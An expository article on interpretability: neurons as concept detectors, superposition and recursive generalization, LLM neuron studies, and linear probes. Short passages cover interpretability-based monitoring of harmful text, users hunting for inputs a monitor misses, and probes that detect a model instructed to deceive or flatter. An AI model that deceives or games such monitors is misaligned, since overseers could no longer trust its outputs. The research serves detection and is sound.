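In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured how well single units would work as detectors, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Of the 60 images that most activate unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that selects only those 60 images finds fewer than 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs do not activate the unit at all.

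Lowering the threshold finds more Monarchs. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The unit's highest informedness is 0.82, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 85.6% for the airplane unit in VGG-16. Yet at this threshold, about 99% of the images the unit flags do not show a Monarch.

As with the dog detector, the base rate explains how both figures can be true. Only one image in 581 shows a Monarch. An informedness of 0.82 could come, for example, from a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 12%. The unit would then flag about 1,170 Monarchs, but also 12% of the other 720,295 images, or about 86,000. Its precision would be

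1,170 / (1,170 + 86,000) ≈ 1.3%

The figure of 99 in 100 also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Informedness ignores the base rate, so at a threshold based on it, almost any imperfect detector looking for one category among a thousand produces mostly false alarms. The stronger evidence against these units is that they miss nearly all of their class at stricter thresholds. When no false alarms were allowed, the best hidden unit that Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet detected only 8% of its class. The result was similar when 5% of the flagged images could be wrong.

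Gale and colleagues also examined 49 units, in three networks, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 photographs, of which 300 were labelled as buses. All 49 units responded more strongly, on average, to buses than to other images. But no unit had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and one unit, which had the highest IoU in its network, had none. The test is somewhat harsh because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if it contains a bus. Network Dissection scores regions within an image instead. Unlabelled buses could explain some of the errors, but they probably don't explain why one unit had no labelled buses in its top 100.

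### Concepts missing from the list

A unit that scores poorly for one concept may be a good detector of something else. Unit 1199 might respond reliably to a pattern that Monarchs share with other subjects, in which case "Monarch" is the wrong label. In Network Dissection, a good detector can also score poorly because its concept is missing from Broden. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image network, responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, a grouping with no ordinary English name.

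Several later methods search for better labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combines the existing labels into logical formulas, so that a unit can match "water OR river" instead of a single word. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends this to a broader range of activations, because a very high threshold shows only part of what a neuron responds to. More flexible labels usually fit better, but some of the improvement comes from having more labels to choose from, so the best-scoring label needs to be tested on new images.

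*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) removes the restriction to a fixed list of concepts and includes a study in which 100 people rated explanations of 60 neurons. Some explanations using the word "bird" got high ratings for precision even though most of the images showed only heads or only wings, so people can evidently be satisfied with a label that is too broad.

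A unit may score low because the concept it matches has no label, but that explanation doesn't help someone who wanted to find Monarchs. It also doesn't show that the unit is coherent. To show that, someone has to name the unlabelled concept and test the unit against it.

### Descriptions written by language models

Most concepts in text have no equivalent of Broden's outlines, and large language models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of another language model. GPT-4 was given passages with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron seemed to respond to. The researchers then tested the phrase by giving a model only the phrase and some text, and having it guess the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between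 the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Detection scoring is an alternative that requires less computation. The second model receives the description and a mixture of passages, and only has to identify which passages activate the neuron. Its answers can be tabulated as hits and misses, like the dog detector's.

The reliability of such scores depends on the passages and the formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring a description. It illustrated the problem with a neuron that activates on pets and a hypothetical test on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

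| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Here the neuron is the detector and the description names the concept. The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall" because it treats the description as a prediction of the neuron. For a neuron that detects pets, precision can't distinguish the description "pet" from the broader "animal", and recall can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". People who judge only a neuron's top images are in effect measuring precision, so they tend to accept descriptions that are too broad.

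Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks. In one, they doubled the number of labels for a neuron by adding random ones to the correct ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. In the other, they deleted half of the correct labels at random, which imitates one that is too narrow. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

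AUROC failed because most concepts are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a cat, half of the cats are black, and a neuron fires on every cat and nothing else. If someone describes it as a detector for black cats, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but the AUROC stays above 0.999 because only one image in 2,000 shows a cat of another colour.

Correlation also failed with the sampling method that Bills and colleagues had used, in which half of the test inputs came from the neuron's highest activations and half were random. For example, a neuron might respond only to dogs but be described as "animals". If other animals appear in 1% of passages, there is a 78% chance that 25 random passages include none of them, so the test usually cannot catch the error. In the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues, adding false labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons with uniform sampling, but for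 only 60% with mixed sampling.

In tests on neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, ordinary correlation was the best score at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. It averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for correlation with mixed sampling. Passing the sanity checks is only a minimum requirement, though. The scores also cover only how inputs affect a neuron's activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) points out that descriptions of how a neuron affects the model's output need different tests.

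Some recent work still relies heavily on how often a neuron activates for its labelled concept, and less on how often it activates for other things. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled 64 neurons in an image network and tested each label on pictures from a Google image search. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the pictures found with it activated the neuron, and 32 neurons passed. For 29 of these, activations were also significantly stronger on pictures of the labelled concept than on others. But the 32 neurons also activated on between 23% and 78% of the pictures found with other labels. The "dishwasher" neuron separated its concept from the rest best, activating on 96% of dishwasher pictures and 25% of the others. In a collection where one picture in a hundred shows a dishwasher, only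 about 4% of the pictures that activated this neuron would show one.

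## Neurons that respond to several things

The "dishwasher" neuron activated on a quarter of the pictures found with other labels. Errors like these may have no pattern, but some neurons respond strongly to two or more recognisable things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that Olah and colleagues described in *Zoom In*. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees only this neuron's activation can't tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

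Other neurons respond to inputs that look just as different but that most people would group together. CLIP is an OpenAI network that learned to match images with their captions. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found CLIP neurons that respond to a particular person in several forms. One activates on photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character and images of the word "spider". The costume and the printed word occur with similar captions. This kind of grouping also causes errors. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

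### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The smallest example has two neurons and three features. Each feature gets a vector of length 1, at 120° to the other two:

a = (1, 0)

b = (−1/2, √3/2)

c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer's activation vector is the sum of the active features' vectors. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's vector, then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is cos 120°, or −1/2.

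| Active features | Dot products with a, b and c | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| a, b and c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the next layer recovers it exactly. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the layer receives the same input as if none were active. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first has a value of 1 for feature a and −1/2 for b or c, and the second is positive for b and negative for c.

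Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, so the readings are almost always right. If each is active in 30% of inputs, the figure rises to 33%. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on artificial features. The networks packed in extra features when features were rare, and left out the less important ones when features were common.

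Larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer with d dimensions, two random directions have a dot product of around 1/√d, which is about 0.016 when d is 4,096. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps typically add an error of about 0.16 to the reading of a feature. A layer can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions, provided only a small fraction are active at once.

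Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, which mixed concepts across its neurons without adding features. Reversing the rotation would have separated the concepts again. But if a layer has more features than neurons, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. For this reason, many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, which look for more features than the layer has neurons.

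Early results on language models seemed to justify the change. When Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons that year found about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which tested seven models for more than 100 features, had more mixed results. Early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature, such as the kind of text being read. As recently as August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson started from the premise, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context.

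### A rival explanation

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire, has since rejected that paper's best-known examples. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that most mixed neurons start with one meaning and extend to neighbouring ones, rather than being arbitrary mixtures. The essay calls this process recursive generalization. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

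On this view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that Cammarata's team found that foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its value. The earlier mistake came partly from feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the generated images tended to include whiskers and fur. The team corrected for this by making the generated images activate the network more like real photographs do, and by also examining what lowers the neuron's value most.

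*Zoom In* also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which can be true of a car as well as a dog.

The two explanations make different predictions about a network that runs short of neurons. Under superposition, it should pack unrelated features together. Cammarata predicts that it will merge related ones, so that a single neuron covers all cars where a larger network has neurons for many kinds. The essay reports this pattern in versions of InceptionV1 that differ 300-fold in size. In a more extreme test described by Leiphone, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons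 were interpretable but broader. One responded to both curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

The result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always makes a network pack features into them arbitrarily. But curves are common in photographs, and superposition works best for rare features that seldom occur together, so even supporters of superposition might expect little of it in an early layer of an image network. A language model is a harder test for the new explanation because it has to handle thousands of rare names and facts.

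Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained version. The essay concludes that the old layer had failed to learn properly. Newer designs don't always make neurons easier to interpret, since batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. An interpretable neuron can also be a poor detector, as the Monarch butterfly unit was.

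A neuron can develop its responses in a sensible way and still have no usable meaning. Leiphone illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but enough steps can connect almost any two things. Watching a neuron acquire these responses in order during training is therefore better evidence of such a history than finding a plausible path afterwards. Even then, no one could tell from the activation alone whether the picture showed flowers or broccoli.

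### The estimate for Qwen3-32B

The essay's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count neuron poles. In many recent language models, each MLP neuron has two weight vectors, a gate g and a second vector u, and its activation for a stream vector h is

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth function that behaves much like ReLU, so the neuron's activation is near zero unless g · h is positive. When g · h is positive, the sign of u · h determines whether the activation is positive or negative. Each sign is called a pole and can have its own meaning.

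Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated until the researchers noticed that the next word was "boat", which their tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

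The essay presents its claims as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three early responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person could name nearly every neuron in a model without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

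Some of the disagreement may also come from treating all parts of a model alike. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, because compression is far more necessary in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 MLP neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. If that is right, directions in the stream could overlap heavily even in a model whose neurons are easy to interpret.

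### Predicting when a neuron activates

The technical evidence for the claim about language models comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this kind of model contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model depends mainly on a neuron's strong activations, and whether a short description can predict those activations.

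The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by how other neurons caused them and how they affected later neurons. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

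The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe what each one responds to. To test the descriptions, they gave them to a second model, which could use a description alone to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind would have undone. The agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

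These results are better than those of the 2023 projects, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" can pass the test even if the neuron also responds to Utah, because few random passages mention either state. If a neuron fires in only one passage out of a hundred, a 5% error rate on both kinds of passage would make most of the predicted activations false.

The passages written by the agents show that a description captures something that drives the neuron very strongly. They are less informative about its moderate activations, where the Titanic neuron's other voyages appear. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends least on weak activations, so ignoring them may be reasonable when explaining the model's output. Ignoring them is riskier when using the neuron as a detector, because a weak activation can still cross a threshold and cause a false alarm.

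### How many neurons a token needs

Because the 92.2% figure comes from a single model, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This time it fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more.

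| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the 286,000 neurons behind a single token of the largest Gemma 3 model would take more than three days at one neuron per second.

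inneratom-ai also found that the original test had left one part of the model untouched, an expert that processes every token. When these neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, where the headline figure implies 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. Another complication is that the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron can look selective simply because it sees only a narrow range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, instead of the router, grouped the tokens. The same may not hold for the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

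These measurements count neurons and don't test what any of them mean. A large count doesn't refute the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But it does show that a model's computation could still be hard to follow even if its neurons were readable.

A narrower question may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". They ranked neurons by their influence on the choice, kept the top ones active and held all the others at their average values. They then measured m, the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms, and calculated

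faithfulness = (m with the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with the full model − m with none)

With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to its ideal value of 1. The other neurons still contribute their averages, which supply everything the singular and plural sentences have in common, so the 200 only have to account for the difference. Reproducing all of the model's predictions is a much bigger task, so it takes many more neurons.

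Arora and colleagues also explain why neurons had looked worse than sparse autoencoders in earlier comparisons. Those studies had measured the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons' activations into an update to the residual stream. Using the activations before that step made the set of important units about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method for ranking influence, neurons matched the autoencoder features on this task. But the test provides little evidence about what a neuron means, because a neuron that helps to choose "are" in one sentence may do something quite different in another.

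### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of the evidence so far concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines the neuron's output instead. Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector w, and when its activation is z, it adds z·w to the residual stream. The context can therefore change the size and sign of what the neuron adds, but not the line it lies along.

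One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The questions are connected by their answers, John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention that name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

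That figure counts occasions on which a neuron was active, not neurons, and a neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions. But the figure suggests that many neurons with puzzling inputs have a simpler effect. Someone monitoring the model could infer from an active "John" neuron that the model is probably about to produce that name, but not whether the conversation is about hacking or the Bible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the pair chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, and tested them as detectors of harmful text.

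Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them for concepts related to the fact. Sharing neurons between facts in this way may help a model store more facts than it has neurons. For example, ten neurons for countries and ten for professions can distinguish 100 combinations, such as "Danish physicist", without any neuron having an arbitrary mixture of meanings. A concept someone wants to detect may therefore have no neuron of its own, even if every neuron in the model is easy to interpret.

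### How the choice of texts affects the label

When a neuron is named from its strongest activations, the name depends on which images were searched. InceptionV1's V-shape neuron would look like a cat-face detector in a collection of pet photographs and a car-front detector in a car dealer's catalogue. Each label could fit the top 50 images in its own collection perfectly, but it wouldn't help predict what the neuron does in the other.

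Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this problem in 2021 for BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron could appear to encode one simple concept when they looked at the sentences that activated it most in one collection of text, and a different concept when they used another collection. They called this an interpretability illusion. Each label accurately summarised the sentences people had seen, so closer agreement among labellers wouldn't have revealed the error.

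The same question applies to the recent work on neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire studies but asks which prompts and documents they used. One of the original reasons for studying the insides of language models was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and ordinary text may contain little that resembles it. The writer suggests testing the neuron descriptions on randomly generated patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, developers' system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The writer also proposes a standard that an explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

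Recursive generalization is another reason for such tests. If neurons come to respond to neighbouring meanings, some of those meanings will be rare, like tornadoes for the Colorado neuron, and a moderately large sample of ordinary text can easily miss them. A monitoring system would be more likely to encounter them, because it would run on far more text than anyone used to label the neuron, and some users would deliberately search for unusual inputs.

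### What counts as one concept

The headline percentages depend on how broadly people define a concept. In the essay's example, one person might count closely related idioms in two languages as a single concept, while another might count them as two. Under a strict definition, the Spider-Man neuron responds to several concepts, since it responds to a costume, a drawing and a word, but under a loose enough definition even the neuron that responds to both rapeseed flowers and broccoli responds to one very broad concept. Tigges and colleagues accept that this choice can determine whether a neuron counts as polysemantic, so they give more weight to what a neuron does in the computation than to whether its inputs look alike. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little compared with why different things share a neuron.

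If a neuron groups things by shape, it seems right for people studying how the network works to count that group as a concept, whether or not English has a word for it. The neuron's activation helps to explain what the next layer does. If the grouping were arbitrary, they would first have to find other features to study. Several of the measurements also don't depend on how a concept is defined, including how much the loss changes when a neuron is removed and how well a written description predicts the neuron's activations on new text.

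Once someone has chosen what to detect, a neuron's errors as a detector don't depend on whether it is called polysemantic. Suppose a neuron that responds to V shapes flags 100 photographs, all containing V shapes, of which 40 show cats, 40 show cars and 20 show foxes or flames. Its precision is 100% as a detector of V shapes and 40% as a detector of cats. Naming it a V-shape neuron settles whether it is polysemantic, but someone looking for cats still has to sort through 60 photographs of other things. To do better, they would need to combine it with other neurons, such as one that responds to fur.

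## Directions fitted to labelled examples

Researchers can look for a concept such as "cat" in a layer even if no single neuron represents it. They collect photographs with and without cats, record the layer's activations on each one, and fit a weight for every neuron so that photographs with cats score higher than the others. The resulting classifier is a linear probe, and its weights define a direction in the layer's activation space. When the label is a concept that people chose, researchers call this direction a concept activation vector.

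Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the strict definition. The vector w, together with a constant b, must satisfy

w · h + b > 0 for every activation vector h from an example with the concept

w · h + b < 0 for every h from an example without it

Real examples rarely separate this cleanly, so researchers usually accept a direction that classifies most of them correctly. They also use the direction to test how sensitive a network's predictions are to the concept.

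### From one filter to many

A single neuron is a direction in which every weight but one is zero. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much the other weights help. They reused the outlined images and thresholds from Network Dissection, so each filter in AlexNet was either on or off at each position. For each of 682 concepts, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer and marked the positions where the weighted sum was positive. On images not used for fitting, they compared how well these positions and those marked by the best single filter overlapped with the true outlines. In a separate test on 1,189 concepts, the probe predicted only whether an image contained the concept.

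Combinations did better on average in both tests, and much better for some concepts. Even for colours, which seem simple, they were up to four times better. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, performance levelled off or peaked at different points for different kinds of concept.

| Task | Kind of concept | Filters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the concept | Materials and object parts | 8 |
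| Outline the concept | Objects | 16 |
| Outline the concept | Colours | 128 |
| Decide whether it is present | Scenes | about 15 |
| Decide whether it is present | Most other kinds | about 50 |

Single filters did badly partly because their activations often stayed below the threshold. On many images that contained a dog, for example, the best dog filter never reached it, so its overlap was zero.

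In the last layer, the best single filter still beat the combination for about 24% of concepts in the outlining test and 12% in the test of deciding whether an image contained the concept. Most of these concepts had few examples. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination lost in the second test, 103 had at most 20 positive training images. With so few images, the combination's 256 weights can easily fit accidental features of those images.

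The task also changed the direction. Both "dog" directions detect dogs, but the one fitted for outlining them was nearest to the directions for "cat" and "horse", while the one fitted for deciding whether an image contains a dog was nearest to those for "muzzle" and "paw".

### Two ways to compute a direction

The usual method is logistic regression. The probe converts its score into a probability,

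p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

The alternative requires no training. It averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The difference of means is the vector μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation vector of the examples with the concept and μ⁻ is that of the examples without it.

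Difference of means and logistic probes treat noise differently. Suppose a concept raises each of two neurons by 2 on average, and the rest of the input adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the first neuron and 5 in the second. The difference of means is (2, 2), which weights the neurons equally and so includes all of the second neuron's noise. Its AUROC is 0.71. A logistic probe with plenty of data would settle near the direction (1, 0.04), which almost ignores the noisy neuron, and reach an AUROC of 0.93.

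The difference of means can make the same adjustment if one multiplies it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the examples around their own group's mean:

v′ = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This is linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that it gives the same direction as logistic regression when data are unlimited and both groups vary in the same way.

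But the unadjusted vector (2, 2) correctly describes how the activations change when the concept appears. Marks and Tegmark used both methods to compute truth directions from simple statements about cities, then used those directions to shift LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77. The two methods were still about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, the logistic direction's effect was 0.55 and the difference of means' was 0.58.

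In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a linear probe can almost always separate 200 examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Many directions fit equally well, and which one the probe finds depends on the penalty. With equal numbers of examples on both sides, a very large penalty brings the logistic direction close to the difference of means. The choice of penalty can matter even when the probe works well on new data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied probes that predict a continuous quantity and found that, without a penalty, they could predict new data very well from directions that had no effect on the model's behaviour. A penalty favoured directions that the model uses. The paper's theory doesn't yet extend to logistic probes.

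The difference of means can't overfit in the same way, but each average contains sampling error. If two people each compute the vector from their own n examples per side, the expected cosine between their vectors is roughly

n / (n + k)

where k is twice the total variance within a group, divided by the squared distance between the two group means. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

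Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is better for every concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they gave the model the same unfinished true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and read the activations only on the statement. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the reverse was true. They attribute this partly to the data.

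### Baselines for a probe's accuracy

A probe is trained, so it can learn a label that the layer doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes do this. They trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word belongs to, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. In this control task, "cat" might always have tag 17 and "ran" tag 4. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

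Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorises so well that we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. By accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer is hardly better than the untrained network, which combined ELMo's word vectors using random weights. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can easily identify each word from the untrained network's output, and most words are usually used as the same part of speech. Identifying the word is harder from the second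 layer, so the probe has to rely more on what ELMo computed from the context.

Later papers accepted the need for a baseline but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so a probe that only memorises each word's tag can solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe. Selectivity is still a standard check, and Barez and colleagues describe it in their 2026 survey.

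Training a probe on random labels can reveal memorisation, but not whether the probe has found a real difference between the two groups of examples other than the intended one. When the label distinguishes two sets of texts, Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, therefore asks for a further baseline, the best classifier one can build from the surface of the texts without using the model.

### What a failed probe leaves open

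A linear probe can fail to find a concept even when the layer distinguishes it perfectly. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a network that sorts pictures into tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose two numbers in its last hidden layer place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, which is all the network needs. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, because any linear score has the same average over tigers and zebras as over lions and cows. Multiplying the two numbers does separate them, because the product is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones.

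Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted linear and nonlinear classifiers to the same concepts in networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples of each concept and 200 counterexamples. The nonlinear classifiers were substantially more accurate on new examples, most clearly in the deepest layers. Hewitt and Liang found something similar for sentence structure. Even after they tuned both probes to memorise less, a probe with two hidden layers was 92.8% accurate at finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, compared with 91.0% for a simpler probe.

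A more flexible probe can also learn more of the labelling on its own, as one did when it scored 92.8% on random tags. A nonlinear probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that the layer represents the concept in a form the rest of the network can use.

The fit can also fail because there are too few examples, as there were for many of the concepts in Fong and Vedaldi's study, or because the labels are inconsistent. In a language model, the information may be in another layer or on another token. Braun cites a survey by Yonatan Belinkov for the consensus that a negative result is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the result applies only to linear decoding at the location tested.

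### Two million synthetic stories

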